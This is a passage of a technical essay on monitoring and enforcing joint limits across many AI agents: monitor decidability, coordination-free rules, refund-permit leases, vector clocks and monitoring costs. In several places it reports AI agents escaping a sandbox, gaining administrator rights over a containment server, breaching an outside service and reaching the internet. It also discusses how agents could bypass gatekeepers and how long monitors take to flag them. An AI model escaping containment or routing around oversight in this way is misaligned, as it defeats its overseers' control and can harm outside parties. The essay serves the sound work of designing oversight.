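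The database rule is even harder. Suppose each agent may take its database offline if the latest visible state of the other database is "online". If both agents check at about the same time, each monitor correctly evaluates its guard as true, and both databases go down. To prevent this, the agents have to coordinate before they act, for example by passing a token.

*On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems* (Diekert and Muscholl, 2012) shows that, in a model where processes communicate through joint actions, a safety rule avoids this problem exactly when every violation shows up in the causal past of some single event. The rule "no two consecutive *c*s", where *c* is a joint action of both processes, qualifies because both take part in every *c* and can record the last one. The rule "no *a* in parallel with a *b*" does not, because neither event is in the other's past. The monitors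 can report a violation of this rule only if the two processes later perform a joint action, whose past contains both events, and by then it is too late to prevent the violation.

### Monitors that may crash

Causal Past Logic does not address the real-time order of events that no message connects, but the wholesaler sometimes needs to know that order. Suppose agent 1 raises a price from €10 to €12, and agent 2 looks it up and gets €10. That answer was correct if agent 2 looked first, but if agent 1 had already completed the change, the price list returned an outdated price.

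*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) proves that a group of monitors cannot decide this if delays have no limit and any monitor may crash. A monitor cannot distinguish a crashed partner from a slow one, so it must proceed without waiting for the others. The monitors may exchange any amount of information before a request and after the response, but the request and response themselves pass only between one agent and the price list.

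Now suppose both monitors finish their preparations, the two agents make their requests one after the other, and then the monitors continue. If we swap the two requests, each monitor still goes through exactly the same steps and reports the same verdict, even though only one of the orders is correct. Adding a verdict such as "maybe" doesn't help, because the monitors would report it in both cases.

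Castañeda and Rodríguez repeat such swaps to show that these monitors can decide a rule only if it is "real-time oblivious". This means that if the rule permits a run, it also permits every run we get by reordering the events in a finite first part while keeping each agent's own events in order. The result holds for any number of verdict values and any way of interpreting them.

Some rules pass this test but are still undecidable in the strictest sense. One such rule is that a shared counter may be wrong for a while but must eventually show the right total. If a monitor reports an error after a wrong reading, the report may be wrong, because the counter may still correct itself. Monitors can decide this rule only in a weaker sense: on a correct run they may raise false alarms as long as these eventually stop, and on an incorrect run they must keep raising alarms forever.

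Castañeda and Rodríguez also describe how to get around the main result by changing the service slightly. A small program announces each request in shared memory before it is sent. After the response, the program reads all the announcements so far and attaches them to the response. If one operation ended before another began, the second operation's list contains the first one's request. The monitors can use these lists to reconstruct a history that keeps every such ordering.

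The reconstructed history may also put overlapping operations in order, so the monitors can report an error in a correct run. The report still proves that the service is faulty, because the service could have produced the reconstructed history without any monitor noticing a difference. Such a report resembles the verdict "possibly" from predicate detection. With this relaxation, monitors can check that a price lookup always reflects the latest completed change. Some rules remain undecidable, including one for a shared ledger that may be temporarily out of date. If the monitors build the shared memory out of messages, more than half of the machines must keep working.

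Crashes cause problems even when the order of events doesn't matter. Castañeda and Rodríguez credit Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers with the first study of this problem, in which the system's state stays fixed while each monitor takes one sample of it. All monitors must report "true" exactly when the samples together satisfy the rule. Some rules can't be checked this way. Suppose the rule is "at least one agent has a current backup", and only agent 2 has one. Monitor 1 starts and receives nothing from monitor 2. If monitor 2 crashed before taking a sample, monitor 1 has the only sample and must report "false". Monitor 1 has the same information if monitor 2 is just slow, so it reports "false" then too. But when monitor 2 later adds its sample, the right answer becomes "true", and monitor 1 has already reported "false".

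Later work therefore allowed more than two verdicts, or "opinions", and required only that the collected opinions differ between good and bad cases. Monitor 1 could then report "no backup found so far", and a reader who also has monitor 2's "yes" would know that the rule holds. The number of opinions needed depends on the rule's alternation number *k*, which roughly measures how often the right answer can change as more samples come in. If the system stays in one state, *k* + 1 opinions are enough. If it moves to its next state only after the monitors have finished with the current one, 2*k* + 4 are enough. But someone still has to read the opinions together, which brings back a small central observer.

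If messages arrive within a known time, crashes are much easier to handle. Kazemlou (2017) describes monitors that communicate in synchronized rounds and need only *f* + 1 rounds to tolerate *f* crashes.

### Will the combined records be enough?

Before building any monitors, the wholesaler might want to check that its agents' combined records will always show whether a run was good or bad. This property, called joint observability, holds unless some good run and some bad run leave the same record with every agent. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, proved that an algorithm can check it when there is one observer, but that no algorithm can do so in all cases when there are two or more, even if finite automata can describe the system and the rules.

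A puzzle called Post's correspondence problem shows why. We get several types of domino, each with one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half. The goal is to line up dominoes in a row, using each type as often as we like, so that the top halves spell the same text as the bottom halves. No algorithm can determine for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

We can turn any such set into a system with two observers. Each run of the system is either good or bad, and neither observer can see which directly. During a run, the system picks dominoes one after another. Observer 1 records the type of each domino. Observer 2 records the letters on the top halves if the run is good and on the bottom halves if it is bad. A good run and a bad run leave the same two records exactly when both use the same row of dominoes and the row's top and bottom texts match. An algorithm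 that could check joint observability would therefore solve the puzzle.

Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) link the difficulty to the length of the observed sequences. If the wholesaler limits each run to a fixed number of events and has a finite model of what its agents can do, a computer can in principle compare all possible runs. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that the records are sufficient for one particular system.

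Tripakis and Rudie, in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, study a stricter requirement, that in every run at least one observer can tell from its own record whether the run was good. An algorithm can check whether this condition holds and, if it does, build finite-state observers that each answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" and are never wrong. Checking the condition takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents, but the time grows exponentially with that number. For ten agents, a ten-state system and a ten-state rule, their bound is on the order of 10²³ steps. Building the observers may be harder still, and Tripakis and Rudie suspect, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

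Many useful rules fail this stricter condition. Tripakis and Rudie give an example much like Mukund's, in which every *a* should have a matching *b*. If *a* is a delivery and *b* a payment, someone with both records can check the rule by comparing the two totals. But even when the rule is broken, each record alone could have come from a run that follows it.

### One company's platform and several companies

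These results depend on assumptions that a single operator can often meet. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023), for example, assumes that clocks differ by at most a known amount, that monitors don't fail, and that messages between them arrive unaltered and within a known time. Under these conditions, monitors with partial views can exchange partly evaluated rules in rounds, and after each round they all have the same information. The assumptions are reasonable for a well-run data centre, but much less so for several companies that communicate over the internet.

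| Assumption | One company's platform | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every message carries monitor data | The operator can build this into the software that runs the agents. | The companies need a common format, and each must forward the others' data. |
| The data is accurate | The operator can keep the monitors out of the agents' reach. | Each company has to trust what the others' monitors report. |
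| Delays and clock errors have a known bound | This is realistic inside a data centre, though not for the time an agent takes to finish a task. | Companies can synchronise their clocks, but usually can't guarantee one another's response times. |
| A finite model of the agents' possible actions exists | The operator can write one for a fixed workflow, but hardly for agents that run arbitrary code. | A company rarely knows how another company's agents work. |

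The first two assumptions can also fail on a single platform. Monitors like Bollig's would have attached nothing to the messages that OpenAI's agents left in the package repository in July 2026, so their clocks would have shown the agents as unconnected.

Confidentiality is also a problem when the agents belong to different companies. The tables sent with each message reveal parts of an agent's state, and they may pass through agents that don't need them. The wholesaler could tell a supplier only whether a condition such as "payment approved" is true, and keep the underlying variables private. A digital signature would let the supplier check which company made that statement, but not whether the payment had been approved.

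## When can separate gatekeepers enforce a joint limit, and when must they coordinate?

Ten of the wholesaler's agents grant refunds to customers, and together they may grant at most 1,000 a month. Each agent has its own gatekeeper, which reads a shared count before it approves a refund. If two gatekeepers read a count of 999 at the same moment, each finds room for one more refund and approves one. The total then rises to 1,001, even though each check was correct at the time.

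Gatekeepers can enforce a ban on one kind of action without contacting one another. To enforce a limit on a total, they must either coordinate during the month or divide the allowance beforehand. Dividing it can lead them to refuse refunds that the total limit would have permitted.

### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this fault a check-then-act race. It does limited damage if the count is always accurate and each gatekeeper handles one request at a time. When the 1,000th refund enters the count, at most nine other gatekeepers can be partway through a check that began earlier. Each of them may still approve one refund, but gatekeepers will refuse any request they start checking after that, so the total can't exceed 1,009.

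This bound no longer holds if each gatekeeper reads the total, adds one and writes the result back. Two gatekeepers that both read 400 will both write 401, so the count misses one refund. A slow gatekeeper can even write back an old total, erasing from the count hundreds of refunds that the others granted in the meantime. This is called a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, where it produced no error message.

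A conventional program may need only milliseconds between reading a value and acting on it, but a language model can spend seconds or minutes generating its next action. In an example Khan constructed, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date.

A gatekeeper that reads the count only after the model has proposed a refund avoids most of this delay. To remove the rest, it has to read the count, compare it with the limit and increase it in one indivisible step. Only one gatekeeper can perform that step at a time, so this is already a form of coordination.

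### A test for rules that need no coordination

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) presents a general test called invariant confluence. Several copies of a database start from the same state and process requests separately, each making sure that its own data satisfy a rule. Then they merge their data. The rule is invariant confluent if the merged state also satisfies it, whichever permitted states the copies had reached.

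If a rule passes the test, each copy can check its own data and act at once, because no merge will break the rule. If the rule fails, there are two permitted histories whose merger is forbidden, and copies that are out of contact could each follow one. The copies can prevent this only by delaying or refusing some requests that might be harmless, as with the product condition for separate monitors. Unlike those monitors, the copies eventually exchange their records, so the question is whether they can act before they do.

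For gatekeepers, the state can be the set of actions taken so far, and a merge combines two of these sets. The cap on refunds fails the test because two gatekeepers that start from a shared record of 900 refunds can each grant another 60. Each then has a permitted record of 960, but the merged record contains 1,020, which is over the cap.

A ban on refunds to foreign bank accounts passes, because if neither record contains such a refund, the merged record doesn't either.

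The rule that a payment needs two different approvers can pass or fail, depending on how the company stores approvals. It passes if the record is a list that only grows and a gatekeeper may release a payment once two different agents are on it, because merging two lists never removes an approver. It fails if the record has one field for the first approver and another for the second. One gatekeeper may enter agent 4 in the first field while another enters agent 4 in the second. Each record looks acceptable because its other field is still empty, but the merged record names agent 4 twice.

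The growing list also fails if agents can withdraw their approval. One gatekeeper may release a payment relying on agent 5's approval while another gatekeeper records that agent 5 has withdrawn that approval.

Michael Whittaker's summary of *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (2014)* describes a payroll in which every employee needs a unique number. If two offices choose numbers freely, each may give a new employee number 17. They can avoid this by agreeing once that one office uses odd numbers and the other even ones. Every job on the payroll must also belong to an existing employee. The offices can safely add jobs separately as long as neither deletes employees. Otherwise, one office may add a job for someone the other is deleting.

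The paper's extended version concludes that databases can enforce many common rules without coordination, but not all, and that avoiding unnecessary coordination made some workloads about ten times faster. The test isn't always easy to apply, and Whittaker and Hellerstein study that problem in *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance*.

Only states the copies can reach matter. A record in which gatekeeper 1 has granted 500 refunds satisfies the cap of 1,000, but it can't arise if gatekeeper 1 may grant only 100. If each of the ten gatekeepers has a personal limit of 100, any records they can reach will merge safely, so the cap passes the test it failed before.

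### Three ways to keep the refund limit

The wholesaler can choose among three arrangements:

- A central counter approves each refund and adds it to the total in one step.
- Fixed quotas give every gatekeeper 100 refunds at the start of the month.
- Leases give the gatekeepers permits in batches of 25. One permit is good for one refund, and a gatekeeper that runs out asks a central server for another batch.

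To compare them, assume that a round trip to the server takes 30 milliseconds. One agent serves the largest market and receives 640 valid refund requests, spread evenly over the month. The other nine receive 40 each, for a total of exactly 1,000, so an ideal arrangement would grant every request.

| | Central counter | Fixed quotas | Leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds granted | 1,000 | 460 | 910 |
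| Refunds refused although the limit allowed them | 0 | 540 | 90 |
| Successful requests to the server | 1,000 | None | 40 |
| Added delay per refund | 30 ms | None | About 1 ms on average |
| If the server fails | Refunds stop until it returns. | No effect | Each gatekeeper can use the rest of its batch. |

With quotas, the busy agent's gatekeeper has to stop after 100 refunds, even though the others leave 540 of theirs unused. With leases, the nine quieter gatekeepers take two batches each, or 450 permits in all, and use only 360. That leaves 550 for the busy agent's gatekeeper, which has to refuse its last 90 requests even though the others still hold 90 unused permits.

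Smaller batches reduce this waste but require more contact with the server. When the server runs out of permits, each of the other nine gatekeepers can have up to 24 left, so the group can fall short of the limit by up to 216 refunds. Batches of ten reduce that maximum to 81, and batches of one make the server a central counter. The server can also ask for unused permits back, but it can't reissue them until the gatekeepers reply.

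If a gatekeeper crashes while it holds a batch, the server can't determine how many of the 25 permits were used. If the batch has an expiry date, the gatekeeper will grant no more refunds from it after that date, with some allowance for clock error. But the server still has no record of how many refunds were granted before then, so it has to count all 25 permits as used until someone recovers the gatekeeper's records.

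The server needs reliable storage for the same reason. If it restarts without its record of earlier batches, it may hand out 1,000 new permits. A backup server can cause the same problem if it takes over while the main server is still running.

Databases often process requests so quickly that an extra 30 milliseconds would be a serious delay. That delay would barely slow an agent that takes several seconds to decide on a refund, so a central counter is a sensible default for the wholesaler. Leases make more sense if refunds have to continue during an outage.

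The choice also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A single organisation can run the counter itself. Companies that share a limit would have to agree on who runs it and trust that company's count, so they may prefer to write fixed quotas into a contract. On the open internet, nobody can issue permits to every agent.

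### Locks and snapshots for language-model agents

Agents that share one data store can leave the coordination to the store, as database users have done for decades. Khan examined how well this works when a language model does the work between reading and writing. He described four ways it can go wrong:

- In stale generation, a value changes while the model is still working from the old one, as in the flight booking.
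- In a causal cascade, an agent builds on another agent's result that a third party later withdraws.
- In tool-effect reordering, tool calls take effect in the wrong order.
- With a phantom tool, an agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts.

Each of these faults resembles a known database fault, so Khan doesn't claim that they are new. The differences are that a model may work for minutes, the available tools can change during that time, and nobody can undo an email or a payment.

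Two standard methods protect against stale generation. Locking gives an agent exclusive use of the data until it finishes. Serializable snapshot isolation lets agents work at the same time from snapshots of the data, but if something an agent's result depended on has changed, the system rejects that result and the agent has to start again.

A snapshot alone isn't enough to enforce a joint limit. Two agents might each see that the other's database is online and then mark their own as offline. Because they change different entries, a system that checks only whether two agents changed the same entry accepts both changes, and both databases end up marked offline. Database researchers call this write skew. To prevent it, the system must also check that what each agent read is still true. Khan tested a version that skips this check for agents that write nothing to the store, and it missed stale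 results in 3% of cases on one set of tasks.

Khan checked the 274 steps of the proofs with Verus, a program that verifies software written in Rust. He proved that his detectors find every case that meets the formal definitions and report no others. He also proved that locking and serializable snapshot isolation prevent stale generation, and that further mechanisms prevent the other three faults. The proofs assume that the computer's basic locks work correctly. They don't show that agents always make progress, so agents might still wait for one another forever.

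In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions on one type of task, 35% on another and 100% on a third. These figures don't show how common the fault is in practice, because Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce extreme results. Khan used another 1,800 sessions, divided between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to measure how much protection increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude. Serializable snapshot isolation increased it by about 8% on one type of task and made no clear difference on the others.

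The evidence for the other mechanisms is weaker. Khan tested the protection against causal cascades with models from three families. It worked in all 120 sessions in which supervising agents withdrew their plans, though a true failure rate of up to about 2.5% is compatible with that result. He tested the protections against reordered effects and phantom tools only on artificial schedules, without live models. The fault occurred in all 1,000 trials without the protections and in none of the 1,000 with them. Reordering is still a practical concern, because Khan also produced it in an unmodified component of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents.

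The proofs also assume that a model always produces the same output from the same input. Most models give varying answers, though some systems avoid the problem by recording a model's output and reusing it when they repeat a step. When answers vary, Khan's detector can show that an agent worked from an old value, but not that it would have acted differently with the new one. This matters for the flight booking, where the agent might have made the same mistake anyway, but not for a numerical cap, because 1,001 refunds break the limit whatever the agents would have done with an up-to-date count.

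### Different approvers without independent review

Coordination can ensure that two different agents approve each payment, but not that either of them really examined it. Suppose agents 4 and 5 both submit payments, and each needs the other's approval. If each approves everything the other submits, every payment has an approver who didn't submit it, so a gatekeeper with a complete and current record would let them all through.

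The company probably wants a second agent to look for errors, and a rule about names can't guarantee that. To test whether the reviews are independent, the company could check whether agent 5 approves agent 4's payments more readily than similar payments from other agents. It could also insert payments with deliberate errors and count how many each reviewer catches.

Assigning reviewers at random makes trading favours less useful. With ten agents, agent 5 would review agent 4's payment only one time in nine. But if all ten run the same model, they may overlook the same errors without colluding. A person or an agent running a different model is therefore a better safeguard for large payments.

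### From one proven gatekeeper to ten

A proof about one gatekeeper doesn't automatically hold for several copies. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, give a useful example. In their design, a model can't act directly but has to submit a structured request with a reason. The gatekeeper compares the request with the company's policies and the real state of the system, and only then carries it out. They prove that every executed action had an approved request, under four assumptions:

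- The gatekeeper always gives the same decision for the same request, state and policies.
- An approved request always leads to the same action.
- Nothing can change the system except through the gatekeeper.
- The gatekeeper has all the information it needs to judge a request.

In a test with 10,000 simulated requests to manage cloud servers, the gatekeeper blocked all 2,500 unsafe ones. Fixed policies stopped 93% of them. The other 7% came with reasons that contradicted the system's measurements, such as a claim of overheating when the temperature was normal. The median request took 12.4 milliseconds to handle. The researchers, He and Yu, work for OpenKedge, an organisation that shares its name with their prototype, and nobody outside it took part in the test.

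Suppose the wholesaler runs ten copies of this gatekeeper, each with the refund limit among its policies. Two copies each check a request when the count is 999, and both approve. Each refund had an approved request, as the theorem guarantees, but the total is now 1,001.

The theorem remains correct, but its assumptions no longer fit the system. Each copy can be bypassed, because the other nine can change the system without going through it. Each copy also lacks information it needs, because it doesn't know which refunds the others have approved but not yet carried out. He and Yu write that their design could serve any agent in a multi-agent system, but neither their proof nor their test covers simultaneous checks.

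A race can occur even when the check is short. If the other nine copies together approve nine refunds a second at random times, the chance that at least one approval falls within a given 12-millisecond period is about 10%. A single gatekeeper that finishes each request before starting the next would satisfy the assumptions again. If each request took 12.4 milliseconds, it could handle about 80 a second, far more than the wholesaler needs.

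### Combining separate proofs

If the company does want several gatekeepers, it can use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine proofs about each one. We prove that each gatekeeper meets a guarantee as long as certain assumptions about the others hold. Then we check that the others' guarantees imply those assumptions.

With a shared count, each gatekeeper guarantees that it won't take the total above 1,000, but only if no other gatekeeper adds a refund between its check and its own refund. The limit can be exceeded because none of the others guarantees that. With fixed quotas, each gatekeeper guarantees that it will grant no more than 100 refunds, whatever the others do, so the ten together can't exceed 1,000.

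Promises may also depend on one another. Two agents that share a price list can each promise to write only while holding the token and never to copy it, provided that the other has kept the same promise so far. This arrangement is sound, even though it looks circular, because neither agent can be the first to break its promise.

The same reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If each agent promises to reply after the other replies, both promises hold even if neither ever replies. So gatekeepers that are proven never to exceed a limit may still never approve anything.

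### Ten copies, or any number

If nobody can divide a proof in this way, a program may have to examine the joint states directly, and their number grows as quickly as the number of cuts of a recorded run. Ten identical gatekeepers, each with a count from 0 to 100, have about 1.1 × 10²⁰ joint states. Because they are identical, the program only needs to track how many of them have each count, which reduces the number to about 47 trillion. Even with such shortcuts, the number of states for an arbitrary rule can still grow exponentially with the number of gatekeepers.

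The order of actions causes a similar problem. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues define the verification task for one agent whose plan is a single finite sequence of actions. Two agents with ten actions each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and ten such agents in more than 10⁹². A program doesn't always have to try every order, since many lead to the same result, but checking each agent's plan separately misses all the effects of the order in which different agents act.

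A company may also want a proof that its system stays safe however many agents it adds later. No algorithm can decide whether this holds for every possible design, because any computer program can be run on a row of identical processes that each hold one memory cell. Neighbouring processes pass control back and forth as the program moves through its memory, and they stop if it needs more cells than the row has. If the forbidden event is the program finishing normally, the system is safe at every size exactly when the program never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

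If the program finishes, it uses only a limited number of cells, so the forbidden event occurs in every row that is long enough. If the program never finishes, the event does not occur in any row. An algorithm that could decide whether the event is impossible in rows of every length could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

For a fixed number of processes, an algorithm that examines every joint state will eventually give an answer. But the same construction shows that this task includes predicting any computation that fits into that many cells. All known general methods need exponential time in the worst case.

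These results concern methods that must work for every design. The wholesaler only needs a proof for its own design, and the proof for leases is short. At any moment, each of the month's 1,000 permits is with the server, unused at a gatekeeper, or used for a refund. Handing out a batch moves permits from the server to a gatekeeper, and granting a refund turns one unused permit into a used one. Neither step creates a permit, so the number of refunds can never exceed 1,000, however many gatekeepers there are. The proof assumes that nobody can copy a permit or issue a refund without one.

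### How much would a proof guarantee?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI want AI systems to come with a proof that their actions will satisfy a written safety requirement, given a mathematical model of the world. The refund limit suits this approach well because the proof for leases doesn't depend on how the language models work, how capable they are or whether they cooperate. The company can therefore replace every model without repeating the proof. Khan's results suggest that developers can verify working software of this kind without making agents much more expensive to run.

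The advocates can also answer the objection from undecidability, because engineers don't have to verify whatever system someone gives them. They can choose a design because it has a simple proof, and reject designs too complicated to check.

Critics can reply that the proof for leases assumes agents cannot reach the payment system by another route, which is hard to ensure. The agents in the July incident had gained administrator rights over a shared server that OpenAI relied on to contain them. A proof about a gatekeeper in front of that server would not have covered actions that bypassed the gatekeeper. More capable agents are likely to find more such routes, so the assumption may be least reliable for the agents the company most needs to limit.

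Another objection is that many safety requirements are hard to state formally. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. "At most 1,000 refunds" is easy to formalise, but "do not jointly mislead a customer" has no obvious formal version, and a gatekeeper could perfectly enforce a poor translation. The survey found no approach that was at once free of errors, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to preserve the agents' usefulness.

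A limit can still contain harm that nobody predicted. If each refund is worth at most €50, the refund agents can't lose more than €50,000 a month through refunds, whatever they plan together. But they might also be able to issue discounts or credit notes, which this limit doesn't cover. The wholesaler would do better to limit all money leaving the company and have the bank enforce that limit, because the agents would then have fewer ways around it.

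## What does a view of all agents cost?

When a monitor combines the records of many agents, the agents have to send it messages, their records need extra data and storage, its verdicts arrive late, and somebody has to work out what the records mean. For large groups of AI agents, working out what the records mean is probably the most expensive of these. Delay matters most if the monitor is supposed to prevent harm.

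### Counting without reporting every event

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that together may send at most one billion web requests a day. If every agent reported every request, the monitor could receive a billion reports a day.

The monitor needs far fewer reports if a small error is acceptable. Let *k* be the number of agents, *L* the limit and ε the error the company tolerates, as a share of the limit. Each agent reports once every ε*L*/*k* requests, which is every 1,000 requests for an error of 1%. Each agent then has fewer than 1,000 unreported requests at any time, so together they have fewer than 10 million, or 1% of the limit. If the monitor raises an alarm when the reported total reaches 990 million, it can't miss a violation. By then it has received fewer than *k*/ε reports, which is one million.

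A fixed step is too coarse early in the day, when the reported total may still be zero after several million requests. To stay within 1% of the true total *n* at all times, the step has to grow with the count. *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks* (Huang, Yi and Zhang, 2018) describes a simple method in which an agent reports whenever its own count has grown by a factor of 1 + ε since its last report. Each reported count is then too low by at most a fraction ε, and so is their sum. A count reaches *n* in about (log *n*)/ε such steps, so *k* agents send on the order of (*k*/ε) log *n* reports. With ε = 1%, an agent with 100,000 requests sends fewer than 800 reports.

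The saving is substantial only for large counts. Below 100, each new event raises the count by at least 1%, so the agent reports every one. The wholesaler's ten refund agents share a limit of 1,000, so they would save almost nothing and may as well report every refund.

A randomised scheme can beat this order of growth, though no deterministic one can. After each request, an agent sends its current count with a small probability *p*. The monitor takes the last count it received from that agent and adds 1/*p* − 1, roughly the number of requests it expects to have missed. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel when the monitor adds them up. The typical error is at most 1/*p* for one estimate and √*k*/*p* for the sum of all *k*. To keep the sum's error at ε*n*, the agents use *p* = √*k*/(ε*n*). They send on the order of √*k*/ε reports each time the total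 doubles, and so on the order of (√*k*/ε) log *n* over the whole run.

This lower cost depends on several conditions:

- The monitor must be able to send messages back, because the agents have to lower *p* as the total grows. Huang and colleagues prove that with one-way reports, chance brings no such saving.
- The number of agents must be at most 1/ε². With more agents, an additional cost of order *k* log *n* takes over.
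- The estimate is good only with a certain probability at any one moment. With the value of *p* above, the error is at most 2ε*n* at least three times out of four. Running several copies and taking the median makes the estimate reliable throughout the run, at extra cost.
- The moment that matters must not depend on the random choices. An agent that could see them might wait until the estimate was badly wrong.

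Counting distinct items, such as the outside organisations that the agents have contacted, is harder. Two agents that each report 50 organisations may have contacted anywhere from 50 to 100 between them, so the monitor can't just add the counts. It needs information about which names overlap. *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Woodruff and Zhang, 2011) proves that this takes on the order of *k*/ε² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, if every message passes privately between one agent and the monitor. The bound holds even if the monitor needs the number only at the end.

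Broadcasting reduces the communication the task requires. The agents first agree on a random selection of names, small enough to contain about 1/ε² distinct ones. One agent publishes its names from the selection, and each later agent publishes only those of its own that are not yet on the list.

The following figures are for 10,000 agents and an error of 1%. They ignore constant factors, so they show how the methods compare in order of magnitude and don't predict real traffic.

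| Task | Order of cost | 10,000 agents, 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Count events without chance | (*k*/ε) log *n* messages | 1,000,000 × log *n* |
| Count events with chance | (√*k*/ε) log *n* messages | 10,000 × log *n* |
| Count distinct items by private message | *k*/ε² bits, apart from logarithms | 100 million bits |
| Count distinct items by broadcast | *k* + 1/ε² bits, apart from logarithms | 20,000 bits |

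Randomization reduces the number of messages needed to count events by a factor of 100. With 10,000 agents, the condition *k* ≤ 1/ε² only just holds. At this size, a simple random sample of the events is as good, again ignoring constants.

Even the largest figure in bits is only 12.5 megabytes. Researchers worked on these bounds partly for sensor networks, where every radio message uses battery power. In a data centre, the messages needed to track totals will rarely be the obstacle to monitoring.

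The bounds assume that counts never fall. If the number of offline databases keeps switching between 0 and 1, a count within 1% has to be exact, so the agents have to report every change.

### Clocks and storage

Unlike a total, many joint conditions depend on the order of events. A full vector clock tracks causal order with one counter for each agent. With 8-byte counters and 1,200 agents, about as many as used the July message board, it adds 9,600 bytes to every message.

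Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that no shorter list works for every run if the monitor compares lists entry by entry. An example with *n* agents in a circle shows why. Each agent starts, sends a message to every other agent except its left neighbour, then reads the messages it has received and finishes. Let *aᵢ* be the start of agent *i* and *bᵢ* the finish of its left neighbour. Then *aᵢ* happened before every *bⱼ* except *bᵢ*.

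Suppose every event has its own list. Since *aᵢ* did not happen before *bᵢ*, at least one entry must be larger in *aᵢ*'s list than in *bᵢ*'s. If the lists have fewer than *n* entries, two agents *i* and *j* must share such an entry. The values in that entry would have to satisfy

*aᵢ* > *bᵢ* ≥ *aⱼ* > *bⱼ* ≥ *aᵢ*,

because *aⱼ* happened before *bᵢ* and *aᵢ* happened before *bⱼ*. That is impossible.

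The extra 9,600 bytes can be many times the length of a short message, but they add up to only about 0.7 gigabytes for 70,000 messages, roughly the traffic on the July board. A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody knew in advance which 1,200 would communicate. Clocks with room for 30,000 agents would take 240,000 bytes each.

A sparse clock omits counters that are still zero and labels each remaining counter with its agent's number. With 4-byte agent numbers and 8-byte counters, each entry takes 12 bytes, so the sparse clock is shorter as long as fewer than 800 of the 1,200 agents are in a message's past. It loses no information and suits a company whose agents work in small, separate teams. If every agent reads the same board, most agents soon have most of the others in their past, and the sparse clock is no longer shorter.

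Agents can also share one counter per group. Forty groups of 30 agents need only 320 bytes. At each event, an agent raises its group's counter above the highest value it has received for that group. If one event influenced another, the two still appear in the right order, but some concurrent events now look ordered too. A monitor might therefore miss an overlap between two outages because one appears to end before the other begins. The wholesaler can avoid this for its database rule by giving the two database agents their own counters and grouping only the agents that answer mail.

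Recovering missing metadata later can take more work than recording it at the start. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, although eight bytes per action would have been enough to store them. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those times within the limits on time and computing. The investigators developed their own method to estimate them and tested it on 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times.

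Full records take up much more space than clocks. According to CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, OpenAI's internal log platform, which isn't limited to records of AI agents, processes more than 9 petabytes (9 million gigabytes) a day. A single fix to the program that collects the logs halved its processor use and freed 30,000 processor cores, so collection alone had needed about 60,000.

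### A complete view comes late

A total stays fairly accurate even when reports arrive late. At a billion requests a day, or about 11,600 a second, a five-second delay leaves the monitor's total short by another 58,000 requests, which is tiny compared with the 10 million it already allows for.

Joint states are more sensitive to delay. A monitor can confirm that no two of 1,200 agents had write access at 10:00 only after it has every agent's record up to that time. If each report arrives within a second 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 1,200 arrive within a second only 30% of the time, so the monitor usually has to wait longer than a second.

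An idle agent that sends nothing also looks the same as a slow one, so agents have to report regularly even if nothing has happened. If 1,200 agents each report once a second, they send 104 million messages a day. Reporting once a minute reduces that to 1.7 million, but the monitor's view can then be a minute old.

A monitor can raise an alarm sooner than it can rule out a violation. Two records may be enough to show that two agents had write access at the same time, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for the other 1,198.

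The conflict is most severe when a gatekeeper has to approve an action. However long the gatekeeper waits for the other agents' records, its consistent view describes a past state, and another agent may have acted since. As with the shared refund count, the gatekeeper can rely on what it reads only if the other agents wait too, which requires a lock or a token.

OpenAI currently checks agents soon after they act. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of several layers. In the most advanced training runs, a second model reviews an agent's reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room in its context. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

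OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in July with these monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point when the real agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of this test. In a real incident in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

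Delays of this length leave time to interrupt an attack that takes days, but they are far too long to stop a payment or a deletion, which may do all its damage in one call. These are also the delays for detecting signs visible in a single agent's behaviour. A monitor that first had to combine several agents' records would probably take longer.

### Working out what the records mean

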